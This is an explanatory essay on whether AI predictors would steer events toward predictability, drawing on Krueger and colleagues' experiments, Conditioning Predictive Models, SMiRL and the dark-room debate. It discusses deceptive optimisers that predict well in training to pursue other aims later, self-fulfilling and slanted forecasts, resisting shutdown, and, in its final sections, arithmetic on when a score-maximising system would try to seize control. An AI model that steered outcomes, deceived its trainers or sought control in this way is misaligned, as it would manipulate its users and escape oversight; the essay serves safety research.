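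The standard learner passed. Population-based training again produced failures, even when the outer loop selected after every step, so that its horizon was no longer than the learner's. Krueger and colleagues attribute these failures to a correlation between a learner's current behaviour and its previous move. A learner that switches to betrayal scores 0.5 once. After that it scores −0.5 while steady cooperators score 0, so the outer loop tends to replace it. As a check, they tried an outer loop that maximises total reward over a set number of steps and doesn't exploit this correlation. It produced cooperation only when that number was greater than one. An outer loop can therefore undo short-sightedness either by optimising over more than one step or by exploiting the correlation.

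*Q-learning* failed even without an outer loop. It keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Here it gave no weight to future rewards and acted at random one step in ten. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

This happens because the learner doesn't keep track of its previous move. While it is cooperating, its rare random betrayals earn 0.5 and raise its estimate of the reward for betrayal. Once that estimate overtakes the one for cooperation, the learner starts betraying in almost every round. Nearly all of these betrayals follow another betrayal and earn −0.5, so the estimate soon drops and the learner goes back to cooperating. The cooperative phase lasts much longer because betrayals are rare in it, so the estimate for betrayal rises slowly. Both estimates stay around −0.07, so they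 don't show that betrayal gives a higher reward than cooperation in every round.

This failure occurred only when the experimenters placed the learner in a cooperative state and gave it an invented memory of an unrewarding betrayal. Without these, it always learned to betray, and even with them only 10 of 30 runs ended in cooperation. But the pattern persisted in runs of 50,000 steps, so it wasn't limited to early learning. Setting the weight on future rewards to zero therefore doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, although the experiment provides little evidence of how often this would fail in practice.

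### A simulated news site

The third experiment, which is closer to a commercial product, simulates a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. When a user arrives, a small neural network predicts which article they will click and uses its prediction to choose the top article. Seeing that article always increases the user's interest in its topic. It also changes how likely that type of user is to return, depending on how much they like what they see. The network's predictions can become more accurate in three ways: it may learn users' tastes, the articles it chooses may change those tastes, or users who are hard to predict may stop returning.

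Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 networks each, with and without an outer loop that copied the most accurate networks every ten steps. With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users on the site changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a site typically had only one type of user left.

A network that learns faster will also shape its users faster, so these results alone don't show that the outer loop favoured steering. Comparing networks of equal accuracy is more informative. Among networks with low accuracy, the outer loop produced less drift in users and interests than ordinary training did. It produced more drift only above 60 per cent accuracy, and Krueger and colleagues infer that only relatively strong predictors can exploit the opportunity to steer.

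If the same were true of real systems, tests on weak models could miss a problem that appears in stronger ones. However, the 60 per cent threshold comes from a toy environment in which every recommendation changes the user by design. The results also held only when the types of user were about equally common at the start and users' loyalty changed faster than their interests.

The researchers proposed a remedy, *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. A learner that gives up some accuracy to make its surroundings more predictable then leaves the benefit to a rival, so the outer loop is less likely to select it. In the first two tests, this reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection at every step, which still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.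 Context swapping also prevented Q-learning from settling into cooperation.

Rotating the learners among copies of the news site had no significant effect on the drift that the outer loop produced. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the copies become different over time, so the best behaviour in one stops being the best in another. Real environments would pose the same difficulty. A company could rotate its recommenders among cities, but the cities would differ from the start. A system that forecasts a national election could not be rotated at all, because no second country holds the same election.

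### Steering that nobody intended

According to Hudson, the research that followed the 2020 papers on performative prediction dealt mostly with stability, accuracy and training methods. Hudson lists four routes to steering, and the experiments by Krueger and colleagues bear on one of them, selection by something other than gradient descent.

Economic competition, Hudson's other example of such selection, favours steering only if the company that steers gains more than its rivals. Context swapping removes that condition. If two companies forecast the same election and one of them makes the result certain, both can forecast it accurately. Customers then have no reason to prefer the company that steered, unless it saw the change coming sooner. By contrast, two video platforms with separate audiences each keep the benefit of making their own viewers more predictable.

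A model could also come to steer outcomes through the way it generalises from historical data. On old records, a model that picks the best-scoring announcement has the same loss as one that reports its actual probability estimate, so training can't rule out the first kind, and the difference appears only after release.

A model that searches for the best-scoring forecast, whether by design or through an inner optimiser, could find a forecast that steers the world the first time one was available, without ever having been rewarded for steering. The experiments by Krueger and colleagues don't test this possibility, because their learners were too simple to work out a forecast's effects in advance. Those learners came to steer because the outer loop kept the ones that happened to do it.

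Hudson's remaining route to steering is that developers might build powerful models without gradients. Avoiding gradients wouldn't by itself make training reward steering. An evolutionary algorithm that tests candidate models on old records rewards only learning, as gradient descent does on the same records. It would reward steering if it tested each candidate on the outcomes that followed that candidate's release.

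### When the answer is already settled

The same distinction applies to language models trained as forecasters by reinforcement learning. The model reasons about a question, gives a probability and receives a proper score as its reward. What this rewards depends on whether the outcome is already settled when the model answers. If a model with no information from after 2024 forecasts a 2025 election that is already over, the forecast can't affect the result. Training on such questions rewards only learning, as pretraining does. These questions are also convenient because a developer can grade thousands of answers at once, whereas a forecast of next year's election can't be graded until next year.

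Training on questions about future events rewards steering only if people act on the forecasts. A forecast that only the grader sees can't affect the outcome, and neither can a forecast about the past. Once customers read the forecasts and the developer trains on the scores, the reward depends partly on how the forecasts changed the outcomes. A developer could create this incentive by adding customers' questions to the training set, without changing the model, the scoring rule or the algorithm. Krueger and colleagues raise a similar concern about training on human feedback, because a system could improve its ratings by changing people's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

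Even with live questions, the reward for steering depends on what the algorithm compares. One common method has the model answer the same question several times and rewards each answer for beating the group's average. Suppose that the developer publishes one of the answers and grades all of them against the outcome that follows. If $q$ is the true chance after publication, the expected advantage of answer $p_i$ over answer $p_j$ under squared error is

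$$(p_j - q)^2 - (p_i - q)^2.$$

The entropy, $q(1-q)$, is the same for both answers and cancels, as it does in Hudson's zero-sum scoring, so an answer gains nothing by making the outcome more certain. At the bank, publishing a forecast of 100 per cent makes the true chance of a run 94.6 per cent, and an unpublished answer of 95 per cent would score better than the published one. To a first approximation, this training leads to self-fulfilling forecasts, as retraining does. But if the algorithm compares each answer with the model's usual reward on other questions, the entropy no longer cancels, and a published forecast earns an above-average reward for making its own outcome easier to predict.

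## Whether pretrained predictors aim at accuracy

The most capable general predictors start as language models that learn from text people have already written. That training never rewards steering, but a model could still steer later if it had acquired accurate prediction as a goal. Many researchers doubt that it would acquire this goal. Developers use the loss to shape the model, and a model can have a low loss without having low loss as a goal.

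### Grading guesses about finished text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, which *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of reasoning methods, writes as $P_\theta(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)$. Here $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the model. The loss for a document is the log loss added up over its tokens:

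$$L(\theta) = -\sum_n \ln P_\theta(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n).$$

Suppose a document contains the sentence "The bank closed its doors". After the first four words, the model gives "doors" a probability of 50 per cent, "branches" 30 and "accounts" 20. It computes these probabilities from a raw score for each word. The next word is "doors", so the loss is 0.693. Gradient descent raises the score for "doors" in proportion to the 50 points by which its probability fell short of 100, and lowers the other two scores in proportion to their probabilities, 30 and 20.

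The software then supplies the real word, "doors", whatever the model predicted. A model that had put 99 per cent on "branches" would still have to predict the word after "doors", because its prediction never becomes part of the document.

In a comment on *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, Caspar Oesterheld used a toy model to show why this removes any reward for making later text easier to predict. In a version with numbers added, half the training documents continue a certain opening with word A and half with word B. Word B is always followed by the same word, while A is followed by any of ten equally likely words. A model that aimed to make later text easier to predict would favor B.

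| Probability the model gives B | Expected loss on the training documents | Expected loss if the model wrote the text itself |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.844 | 1.844 |
| 90% | 2.355 | 0.555 |
| 99% | 3.459 | 0.079 |

On the training documents, favouring B only makes the first guess worse, since A still turns up half the time. The last column shows the loss on text that the model generates by drawing words from its own probabilities, and favouring B would make that loss much lower. Pretraining never calculates this loss. People let the model write its own text when they use it, after pretraining is over.

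The separation is less complete now that the web contains a lot of text that earlier models wrote. A new model trained on that text learns the earlier models' habits, including any that made their text more predictable. Each document is still finished before the new model sees it, so this is another case of the retraining loop, in which one generation's output becomes the next generation's fixed target.

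### Rules that fit the same records

We can't infer from a model's low loss on finished text what it would do if people read its answers. Let $q_0$ be the chance of an event when nobody reads the model's answer, and $q(a)$ the chance after people read the answer $a$. Nobody had read the model's answers when the training documents were written, so in those records $q(a) = q_0$ for every $a$. Several rules for answering therefore give identical results during training and differ only afterwards. The earlier bank example shows how much they differ, if depositors who hear no forecast behave as they would after a forecast of 50 per cent.

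| Rule the model might have learned | Answer on training records | Forecast of a bank run | Chance of a run afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict as if nobody reads the answer | $q_0$ | 47.6% | 44.6% |
| Give an answer that will be correct once people read it | $q_0$ | 10%, 60% or 90% | The same as the forecast |
| Give the answer with the best expected score | $q_0$ | 97.3% | 93.7% |

The data fit more than one rule, so they cannot show which one the model follows. This is the *underdetermination* problem. Rubi and Johannes add another candidate, a model that predicts people will consult some oracle but does not represent itself as that oracle. More old documents would not help, since they would fit all of these rules equally well.

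A model whose training data has no examples of its answers affecting events may still take such effects into account. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that training neither rewarded nor penalised the model for doing so. The documents also contain many people reasoning about their own influence, such as an official who hesitates to predict a shortage for fear of starting one. A good model of such text must be able to reproduce this reasoning, but it might not apply it to its own answers.

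A pretrained model might also follow none of the rules in the table, because it may not be forecasting the event at all. Asked for next year's news, it could write what a present-day web page claiming to come from next year would say. Hubinger and his co-authors tested for this in *Conditioning Predictive Models* by asking an early OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. The model often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date. But it could also reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100, and it did not flag snow in New York in July as a problem. They tentatively concluded that the model treated text about the future as fiction. A model that does so is not aiming at accuracy about next year. Far stronger models have appeared since, and a developer can teach a model to forecast real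 events by training it on questions with known answers.

Where the training data don't determine which rule a model learns, the outcome depends on which solutions training finds most easily. Rubi and Johannes's argument that honest reporting takes fewer steps counts against the rule that maximises the score, but has less bearing on the other two rules. A model that ignores its readers' reactions avoids the work of finding a self-consistent answer. However, if it already understands how people react to forecasts, it would have to disregard that knowledge for its own forecasts alone.

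### Goals in the text and goals in the model

A low loss describes how well a model performs and does not show that the model is trying to achieve it. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, made the corresponding argument about reward in reinforcement learning in a 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target". Reward changes a network by strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and those computations need not refer to reward. The point applies at least as well to pretraining, where the network does not receive its loss as an input. Separate software calculates the loss and uses it to adjust the network. For example, a model may become good at closing brackets because training strengthened the parts that keep track of open ones, and those parts do not represent loss.

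This shows that a model can achieve low loss without aiming at it, but does not rule out a model that does aim at it. A capable model's training data includes many descriptions of how language models are trained, so the model can represent the idea of its own loss. A mechanism that aimed at accuracy would also make good predictions, so gradient descent would not tend to remove it.

The *simulator* view holds that a model trained on text resembles a law of physics more than an agent that wants accuracy. A law of physics governs both a falling rock and a person planning a robbery without favouring either. Similarly, the model can write a general who wins and then one who loses, and when a character dies, it continues the story. *Taming Simulators* treats prediction-trained language models as simulators rather than agents, but allows that agents could arise by accident inside the simulation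 or on purpose through reinforcement learning. The pseudonymous writer janus gave the idea its best-known form in 2022 with the *prediction orthogonality thesis*, which holds that a predictor can simulate agents with any goals. *Conditioning Predictive Models* accepts the thesis as basically right.

The view explains why the same model will write arguments for a policy and then against it, but it is less reassuring about how the text affects readers. If a prompt describes a famous oracle that takes pride in never being wrong, a faithful continuation may be the slanted forecast that oracle would give. The model would then steer events without having a goal of its own, because it was imitating a character that had one. The danger depends on the character, so a prompt that asked for a cautious weather forecaster would not create it.

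### Predicting through a camera

Hubinger and his co-authors think the simulator picture leaves out too much if it means the model imitates one author at a time. What people write depends on what happens around them, so a model that predicts their text well must also model the world. They compare the training data to the output of a camera. Events lead people to write things, some of which end up on the web, and developers collect and filter some of that. The model has to infer the world behind the text and predict what this process would record next.

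They list nine things a language model might be. They discard four, including a loose collection of rules of thumb and a simulator that picks from a repertoire of people, because they doubt these could keep up as models improve. The table gives the other five, and its last column is an inference from their descriptions.

| What the model might be | How it would choose an answer | Whether it would seek predictability |
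|---|---|---|
| A predictor with a fixed physical camera | Reports what that camera would probably record | Not as an aim |
| A general inductor | Weighs every hypothesis about where its data come from | Not as an aim |
| An agent minimising its loss | Picks the answer with the lowest expected loss on what it takes to be training data | Only if it thinks its answer can affect those data |
| An agent maximising long-run accuracy | Picks answers that help its accuracy over many questions | Yes, even at the expense of the current answer |
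| A deceptive agent | Predicts well in training so that it can pursue another aim later | Only if predictability serves that aim |

They hope training will produce the predictor with a fixed camera, and they think it is more likely to produce that than a well-behaved agent. Their argument is about how much information a model must store. If a model already knows a great deal about the world, "predict the next token" takes very little extra information to specify, whereas "satisfy human preferences" takes a lot. A deceptive agent with a simple aim of its own could therefore be simpler than a system that truly served human preferences, and training might favour it for that reason. The deceptive agent would have much less of an advantage over a true predictor.

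Some of the advantage may remain, because a predictor also has to store a rule for which records count, for example when a website it is predicting has been hacked. A deceptive agent could work out which records count when the question arose. Hubinger and his co-authors suggest making data collection as simple as possible, so that the rule takes less space to store.

Their argument is weak against the two agents in the table that care about accuracy, because if accuracy is a simple goal to specify, it is also a simple goal for an agent to acquire. The harmless predictor differs from an agent minimising its loss in that its machinery produces the answer as a report rather than as a choice. The simplicity of the goal does not determine which of these a system does.

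Even a model that treats its answers as reports has to choose which computations will help its prediction, because it can't simulate the whole world in equal detail. *Conditioning Predictive Models* expects competent predictors to contain some planning of this kind, and raises the possibility that such a planner might fail to distinguish its own computation from everything else. It could then treat other computers, and eventually the rest of the world, as further resources for prediction. This is the closest the paper comes to the extreme case that started the debate. According to the paper, there is little hope of detecting the mistake from behaviour alone, at least without fooling the model about its situation.

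### Whether gradient descent would remove a planner

The argument for expecting that mistake starts from the planning that every good predictor needs. A predictor constantly decides which inputs to attend to and which lines of thought to pursue, and training has shaped all these decisions to improve accuracy. As the system grows more capable, it discovers new ways to improve accuracy, such as making a forecast that brings itself about or getting someone to point a camera at a blank wall so that its images are easy to predict. On this argument, the system's skills would most naturally generalise to using these new options for accuracy too.

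The standard reply resembles Demski's explanation of why training tends to produce myopia, which is that gradient descent weakens whatever makes the current answer worse. In the example with words A and B, a planner that raised the predicted probability of B from 50 to 90 per cent would add 0.511 to the expected loss and gain nothing. If it did this at one position in a thousand, it would still add about 0.0005 per prediction on average. Each training update would tend to weaken the planner, and nothing in training would strengthen it.

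That is a good argument against a planner that keeps trying to steer during training and failing, but not against one that steers only when steering would work. As the bank table shows, an inner optimiser that always gave the answer with the best expected score would answer honestly on finished text, so it would make no errors for gradient descent to correct. Such an optimiser isn't being deceptive either, and might not predict that it will behave differently later. The only pressure against it is that the extra computation may crowd out something more useful in a network of limited size.

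A deceptive optimiser, whose aim has nothing to do with accuracy, faces a harder task. It must predict well throughout training, which requires it to tell training from use. While its judgement is still poor, it will sometimes mistake training for use and be penalised for predicting badly. Sceptics add that a network could behave well in training and then do anything afterwards, including crashing or printing a picture of a paperclip, so there is no particular reason to expect deception.

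Unlike crashing, though, plotting relies on planning, which is useful for prediction. A model that predicts what far-sighted people will write needs some ability to plan over long periods. Hubinger and colleagues worry that training could lead the model to use this ability for its own aims instead of those of the characters it predicts. They consider this less likely in pretraining, which doesn't directly reward long-term aims and, early on, does little to reward a model for understanding its own situation. This protection weakens as models become more capable, because knowing what it is helps a model predict its own earlier outputs, papers on similar systems and text about AI companies.

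The argument from gradient descent rules out clumsy planners but leaves the question open for patient ones. How much that matters depends on whether real networks contain anything like an optimiser that chooses its answers, which researchers have only begun to investigate.

### Thinking ahead and choosing an easier future

Language models compute things in advance, but a model would be steering only if it gave the word it is currently predicting the wrong probability because of what that word would lead to.

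Wu, Morris and Levine, in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024), distinguished two explanations for signs of foresight in language models. In *pre-caching*, the model computes information at the current word that is useful only for later words. In *breadcrumbs*, the information that best predicts the current word also helps with later ones. They compared ordinary models with *myopic* ones, whose training did not adjust the computation at one word to improve predictions of later words. They found little pre-caching in models the size of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, but it became more important in larger models.

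*How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes an informal experiment that suggested the same thing. It compared four ordinary models with four myopic ones, ranging from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The myopic restriction barely reduced performance at the smallest size and reduced it more as the models grew, although the post gives no figures.

Pre-caching does not explain all the foresight in larger models, however. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examined Gemma 2, an open model from Google, by training a simple readout to guess words up to five positions ahead from the model's internal state. The readout relied less on features that looked pre-cached than on features that were useful straight away. This supports the breadcrumbs explanation, because the readout should have relied most on the pre-cached features if pre-caching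 explained the foresight.

How far ahead a model computes also depends on what it has learned to predict. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on an artificial grammar carried information mainly about the next few tokens. Models trained to find paths, where an early wrong turn can ruin the whole route, carried relatively more information about distant steps. Reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before answering, seem to compute even further ahead. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) found that their internal states after each sentence contained probabilities for later behaviours that had not yet appeared in the text. The researchers used these probabilities to choose among candidate sentences and so control what the model did. Although the researchers did the steering, their result shows that the model's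 internal states already contain the information it would need to steer itself.

Rhyme is the hardest case to classify because a model's plan for a later word can change the earlier ones. In 2025 Anthropic researchers examined the internal activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote the second line of a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before starting the line, the model had already activated a representation of "rabbit". When they suppressed that representation, the line ended in "habit" instead, and when they replaced it with one for "green", the model wrote a line that led up to "green".

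Even so, predicting poetry well requires this, because human poets choose the middle of a line to reach the rhyme and a model that predicts them has to do the same. Evidence of steering would have to show that the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in the training text. One could look for words that are rare in the training text but followed by text that is very easy to predict, and check whether a purely pretrained model gives them too much probability. In the earlier example, a model that steered would give B more than 50 per cent.

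Such a test has to look at a model's probabilities, not the text it writes. Developers often have software pick the most likely word every time, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* mentions that one of OpenAI's older pretrained models tended to repeat itself endlessly with that setting. Repetition is about as predictable as text can be. But if a model gives one word 60 per cent and another 40, and the software always takes the first, the software has removed the variety, not the model.

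### Asking a model what its users will do next

A test of whether a model steers the world has to let the model's answers influence the world. In the simple-experiment test from *Conditioning Predictive Models*, described earlier, the tester does this by promising that people will act on the prediction. As a control, the tester asks the same question but promises to ignore the answer. Naming a simple experiment helps a model that aims at accuracy only in the first case, so naming simple experiments more often there than in the control would be a sign of steering.

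This test would not be conclusive, because a helpful assistant that knows people will follow its answer might name a simple experiment because simple experiments make good advice. The tester could control for this by offering two experiments that are equally cheap and equally informative, one with a nearly certain result and one without. Such pairs are hard to find, because an experiment whose result is nearly certain usually teaches people little. A coin-tossing version would avoid this problem. The model would choose whether the tester tosses a fair coin or a two-headed one, and then predict the result.

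Any positive result would also need further checking, since the model might be imitating an agent that likes to be right, and a negative result could come from a deceptive model that recognised the test. Hubinger and his co-authors warn against treating any of their behavioural tests as proof that a model isn't deceptive.

Nobody appears to have published results from the test. The closest recent work is *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), in which language models proposed ideas for experiments and five leading models predicted how much each idea would change a score. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with predictions that explained about half the variation in outcomes. The models were better at predicting whether an idea would help or hurt than at identifying those with large effects. They were no more optimistic about their own ideas than about others' (the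 difference was at most 0.03 standard deviations).

None of this tests steering, because the predictions didn't affect which experiments took place, but it does suggest a better test. A researcher could tell a model, before it proposes ideas, that it will be graded on predicting their results, and then see whether it starts proposing ideas whose results are easier to predict. Today's best models still leave half the variation unexplained, so they could score much better by choosing easier questions, and they are skilled enough to recognise at least some of them.

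Researchers could also give language models the test that Krueger and colleagues used on simpler learners, in which cooperation lowers the present reward and raises the next one. Unlike those learners, a pretrained model has no reward until someone supplies one. Describing the reward in a prompt encourages the model to play a character. Training the model on the immediate reward would be more informative, but it would change the model under study. The published test may well also be in the model's training data.

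### What later training changes

People rarely use a purely pretrained model. Developers follow pretraining with *post-training*, which turns the model into an assistant or an agent that carries out tasks, and much of it is reinforcement learning. *Thinking Machines* describes the language model in this setting as an agent whose actions are tokens or steps of reasoning. In the simplest version, the model writes a whole reply, receives a reward $R$, and changes in the direction

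$$R \sum_n \nabla_\theta \ln P_\theta(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n).$$

This is the pretraining formula with an added factor $R$, but the model now writes the tokens itself, and the same reward multiplies the term for every token. Training can therefore reinforce an early token because of what came after it, which cannot happen in pretraining. For example, a model solving a mathematics problem may learn to start with a method whose later steps it can carry out reliably. This makes the rest of the reply easier for the model, although the reward is for a correct solution, not a predictable one.

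An early experiment by Murphy looked for this kind of foresight in OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which had been fine-tuned to follow instructions, and found that they steered away from toxic text. Murphy expected this because developers had trained the models on completions many tokens long. The models were steering toward text that people would rate well, which need not be the easiest text to predict.

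One hope is that post-training leaves the predictor intact and merely changes the question it answers. Developers often subtract a penalty for straying from the pretrained model's probabilities. If $P_0(x)$ is the probability that the pretrained model gives a reply $x$, $R(x)$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of the training is

$$P^*(x) \propto P_0(x)\, e^{R(x)/\beta}.$$

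This has the form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence. Suppose the pretrained model assigns a probability of 80 per cent to a curt reply and 20 per cent to a helpful one, the helpful reply earns a reward of 1 and the curt one 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. After training, the helpful reply has a probability of 65 per cent. The model behaves as if it were still predicting text, with the added information that the reply is probably good.

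*Conditioning Predictive Models* calls the claim that real models work this way the *RLHF conditioning hypothesis* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback) and considers it plausible but uncertain. The formula describes which replies the model gives, not how it arrives at them. Training might start from a model that predicts a helpful person and then discard everything except that person's ability to pursue goals. Or a good reply might be so complicated to describe fully that an agent that works out what the raters want is simpler. Mixing some pretraining into the later training could help, because the model would have to remain a general predictor.

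Hubinger and his co-authors suggest comparing post-trained models with people on tests of goal-directed behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. A model that predicts human text should show some of this behaviour, since humans do. If a post-trained model showed much more of it than humans do, that would count against the hypothesis, though the model might still be predicting an unusually determined character.

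If the hypothesis is false and post-training does produce agents, their aims will reflect what developers rewarded. Developers reward most assistants for user approval, working code and finished tasks, and for accuracy only where a task calls for it. The main exception is a model trained on forecasting scores, which is rewarded only for accuracy. An agent that cared about finishing tasks could still want money, computers or protection from being switched off, but it would have no reason to want a more predictable world unless that helped it finish its tasks.

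## What a system that sought predictability would do

A system that sought a predictable world might try to take control, or it might only move to quiet surroundings, choose easier questions or slant a few forecasts. Researchers have built small agents with roughly this aim, and what the agents learned to do depended heavily on their environment.

### Agents rewarded for avoiding surprise

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, used reinforcement learning to train agents that had no task except to experience familiar situations. While an agent plays, software keeps a statistical model of the states it has encountered since the start of the episode. When the agent reaches a new state $s_t$, its reward is

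$$r(s_t) = \ln p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t),$$

the logarithm of the probability that the model, fitted to the earlier states, gave to the new one. This is the logarithmic score again, but the software does the forecasting and the agent can raise the score only by acting. The software then adds the new state to its records. Because the agent's actions change what will count as familiar later, it can gain by accepting some unfamiliar states now.

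The researchers chose *unstable* environments, where disruptive things happen whatever the agent does. In Tetris, for example, new blocks keep falling. Suppose the model treats each cell of the board separately, and one cell has been empty 90 per cent of the time. Leaving it empty adds −0.105 to the reward and filling it adds −2.303, so the agent gets more reward if it keeps clearing rows. After training, the agent played almost perfectly, although it received no reward for clearing rows or for staying in the game. In the shooting game Doom, agents learned to dodge fireballs and shoot enemies. A simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself against the ground. When the researchers rewarded agents for novelty instead, the agents piled up Tetris blocks in ever-changing patterns and jumped off the cliff.

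Researchers used a maze environment to test whether an agent would accept more surprise at first in order to have less later. Enemies chase the agent through the maze, and it can escape to a safe room through doors whose positions change every episode. Searching for the doors is more surprising at first than staying put. The agent learned to search only after the researchers added a bonus for exploring. The original reward already favoured the safe room, but the agent did not explore enough to discover it.

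In stable surroundings, the same reward produces little activity. Berseth and colleagues compared the entropy of the states visited by a surprise-avoiding agent, a novelty-seeking agent and an agent acting at random. In Tetris, the surprise-avoiding agent's entropy was 11.9 lower than the random agent's, and the novelty-seeking agent's was 1.5 higher. In the Atari game Berzerk, the surprise-avoiding agent's was 2.9 lower and the novelty-seeking agent's was 17.2 higher. Random play in Berzerk is nearly as unsurprising as the surprise-avoiding agent's play, so avoiding surprise takes little skill. The researchers expected their method to do poorly on most Atari games for this reason.

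Later researchers have mostly combined the idea with others. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) gave an agent that sets energy prices a small added reward for familiarity, and energy use in the simulation became steadier. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent that switches between avoiding surprise and seeking it, choosing whichever moves the entropy further from the level that random behaviour produces. It therefore tends to seek surprise in quiet surroundings.

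An agent that shoots an enemy in a game makes its world more predictable by removing something unpredictable, which is a small-scale version of what worries alignment researchers. However, the agents could only use the moves each game offered. A Tetris agent could not stop the blocks from falling or interfere with the people running the experiment, so its good behaviour is no evidence of how a system that could do such things would behave.

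### Why people do not sit in dark rooms

Neuroscientists have argued about a similar question. According to Karl Friston's *free-energy principle*, living things act to minimise surprise, meaning how improbable their sensations are under their own model of the world. (Free energy is a quantity that surprise can never exceed.) Critics replied that a dark, silent room offers almost no surprises, so the principle seems to imply that people should find one and stay there.

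Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) answered this in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, which is written as a conversation. The principle concerns $H(s \mid m)$, the average surprise of sensations to an agent with model $m$, rather than their entropy $H(s)$, which is low in a dark room. Suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 1 per cent and divides the rest equally among ten familiar sights. Each moment of darkness then has a surprise of 4.6 nats and each familiar sight only 2.3, so the animal can lower its surprise by leaving. An animal that expected darkness 99 per cent of the time would have a surprise of 0.01 nats in the room and would stay. Friston and colleagues point out that such animals exist, since some species have evolved to live in caves.

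The reply works only if the animal goes on expecting light while it sits in the dark. According to Friston, evolution supplies such expectations, because animals whose models suit their surroundings survive. A system that learns quickly from experience might instead get used to the dark. The familiarity-seeking agents start each episode with almost no record, so whatever happens early tends to become familiar. When Berseth and colleagues started the Tetris agent's record with a picture of a checkerboard, the agent arranged its blocks in that pattern.

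Christopher Thornton, the sceptic in the 2012 conversation, objected that a principle this flexible explains very little. He imagined four camera robots at a football match that all minimise surprise and all see a pink blob. One expects the sharp edges of solid objects and crashes into a barrier while seeking a clearer picture. Another judges the image by its own statistics, finds nothing odd and does nothing. A third expects texture and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag. The fourth recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston answered that evolution, or a designer, would keep the robot whose model had the lowest average surprise in its environment.

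In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), Sun and Firestone argued that hunger does not solve the problem, because someone lying in the dark can predict perfectly well that they will get hungrier and die. They added that if people leave because they predict that they will leave, the theory can explain any behaviour in the same way. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark replied in *Controlled Optimism* that some predictions are optimistic and resist contrary evidence. During a famine, for example, the body goes on predicting healthy glucose levels, and this drives the animal to look for food. Seth, Millidge and colleagues answered instead, in *Curious Inferences* (2020), that exploring reduces prediction error in the long run.

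Sun and Firestone responded in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* by imagining a drip and a thermostat added to the room, so that every bodily prediction came true. Most people would still leave. They also argued that a prediction is optimistic only relative to what someone wants, so calling predictions optimistic brings back the desires that the theory was meant to replace. People also often try to stop their own predictions from coming true. Someone who expects to drink too much at a party may ask friends to intervene. And a terminally ill person may still want to explore, and take an exciting trip that will never improve their later predictions.

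These are good objections to a theory of the brain, but they are no reason to worry less about AI. They show that people care about things besides accurate prediction. The drinker cares more about being sober than about predicting correctly, but a system that cared only about accuracy would have no reason to prove its own forecast wrong.

Predictability depends on the model and what it observes, as well as on the world. For example, a light might switch on and off every second. A model that records only how often each state occurs, as in the familiarity experiments, has a loss of 0.693 at every step, while a model that tracks the order of events predicts the light perfectly. A better predictor can therefore predict a busy world accurately and gain nothing by making it still. A very capable predictor has a reason to steer only where uncertainty would remain even with all the available information.

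### Whether a dead world is the most predictable

Hudson takes the comparison between dead and living humans from *Conditioning Predictive Models*, which mentions it briefly to illustrate that highly predictable worlds are not generally good. Neither work calculates which world a predictor would prefer, and the answer depends on what people ask it to predict. Killing everyone would make human speech predictable, but it would do little to make earthquakes easier to predict. If the system forecasts elections, limiting the ballot to one candidate would be enough to make the result predictable.

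Extreme control makes most sense for a system that must predict nearly everything people do. Even then, the system would not need to kill anyone if it could make people follow a fixed routine. It would also have difficulty predicting events while it was taking control, because people would resist in ways it had not seen before, and its errors during that period would count against it.

A system that acted only through its forecasts would also be limited by what its readers were willing to do, because people rarely carry out plans that they expect to end in catastrophe. *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that this gives the system a reason to look for predictable futures that merely seem good to the people reading about them. Readers would find it hard to judge whether a distant and unfamiliar future was actually good.

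### What the score adds up

Whether taking control is worth the risk also depends on how the system adds up its score over time. Suppose each forecast earns one point minus its squared error, and the system forecasts events with 90/10 chances, so it expects 0.91 points per forecast. If it seized control, it could earn the full point every time. If it tried and failed, people would switch it off.

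| What the system aims for | Effect of being switched off | When trying to seize control pays |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total points | It loses 0.91 points per later question | If the chance of success is above 91 per cent |
| Highest average points | Its average stays at 0.91 | At any chance of success, if the attempt causes few errors |
| Lowest total squared error | It avoids a loss of 0.09 per later question | Never, because being switched off is just as good |

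A system that adds up its points is cautious here because it already gets most of the points it could gain. It also needs someone to keep asking questions, so it would lose by killing everyone unless something else could ask them. But if seizing control also let it arrange a thousand times as many questions, all as easy as whether two is an even number, the attempt would be worth making even with a chance of success of only about one in 1,100. Most of the danger would then come from being able to multiply questions, and very little from being able to make people more predictable.

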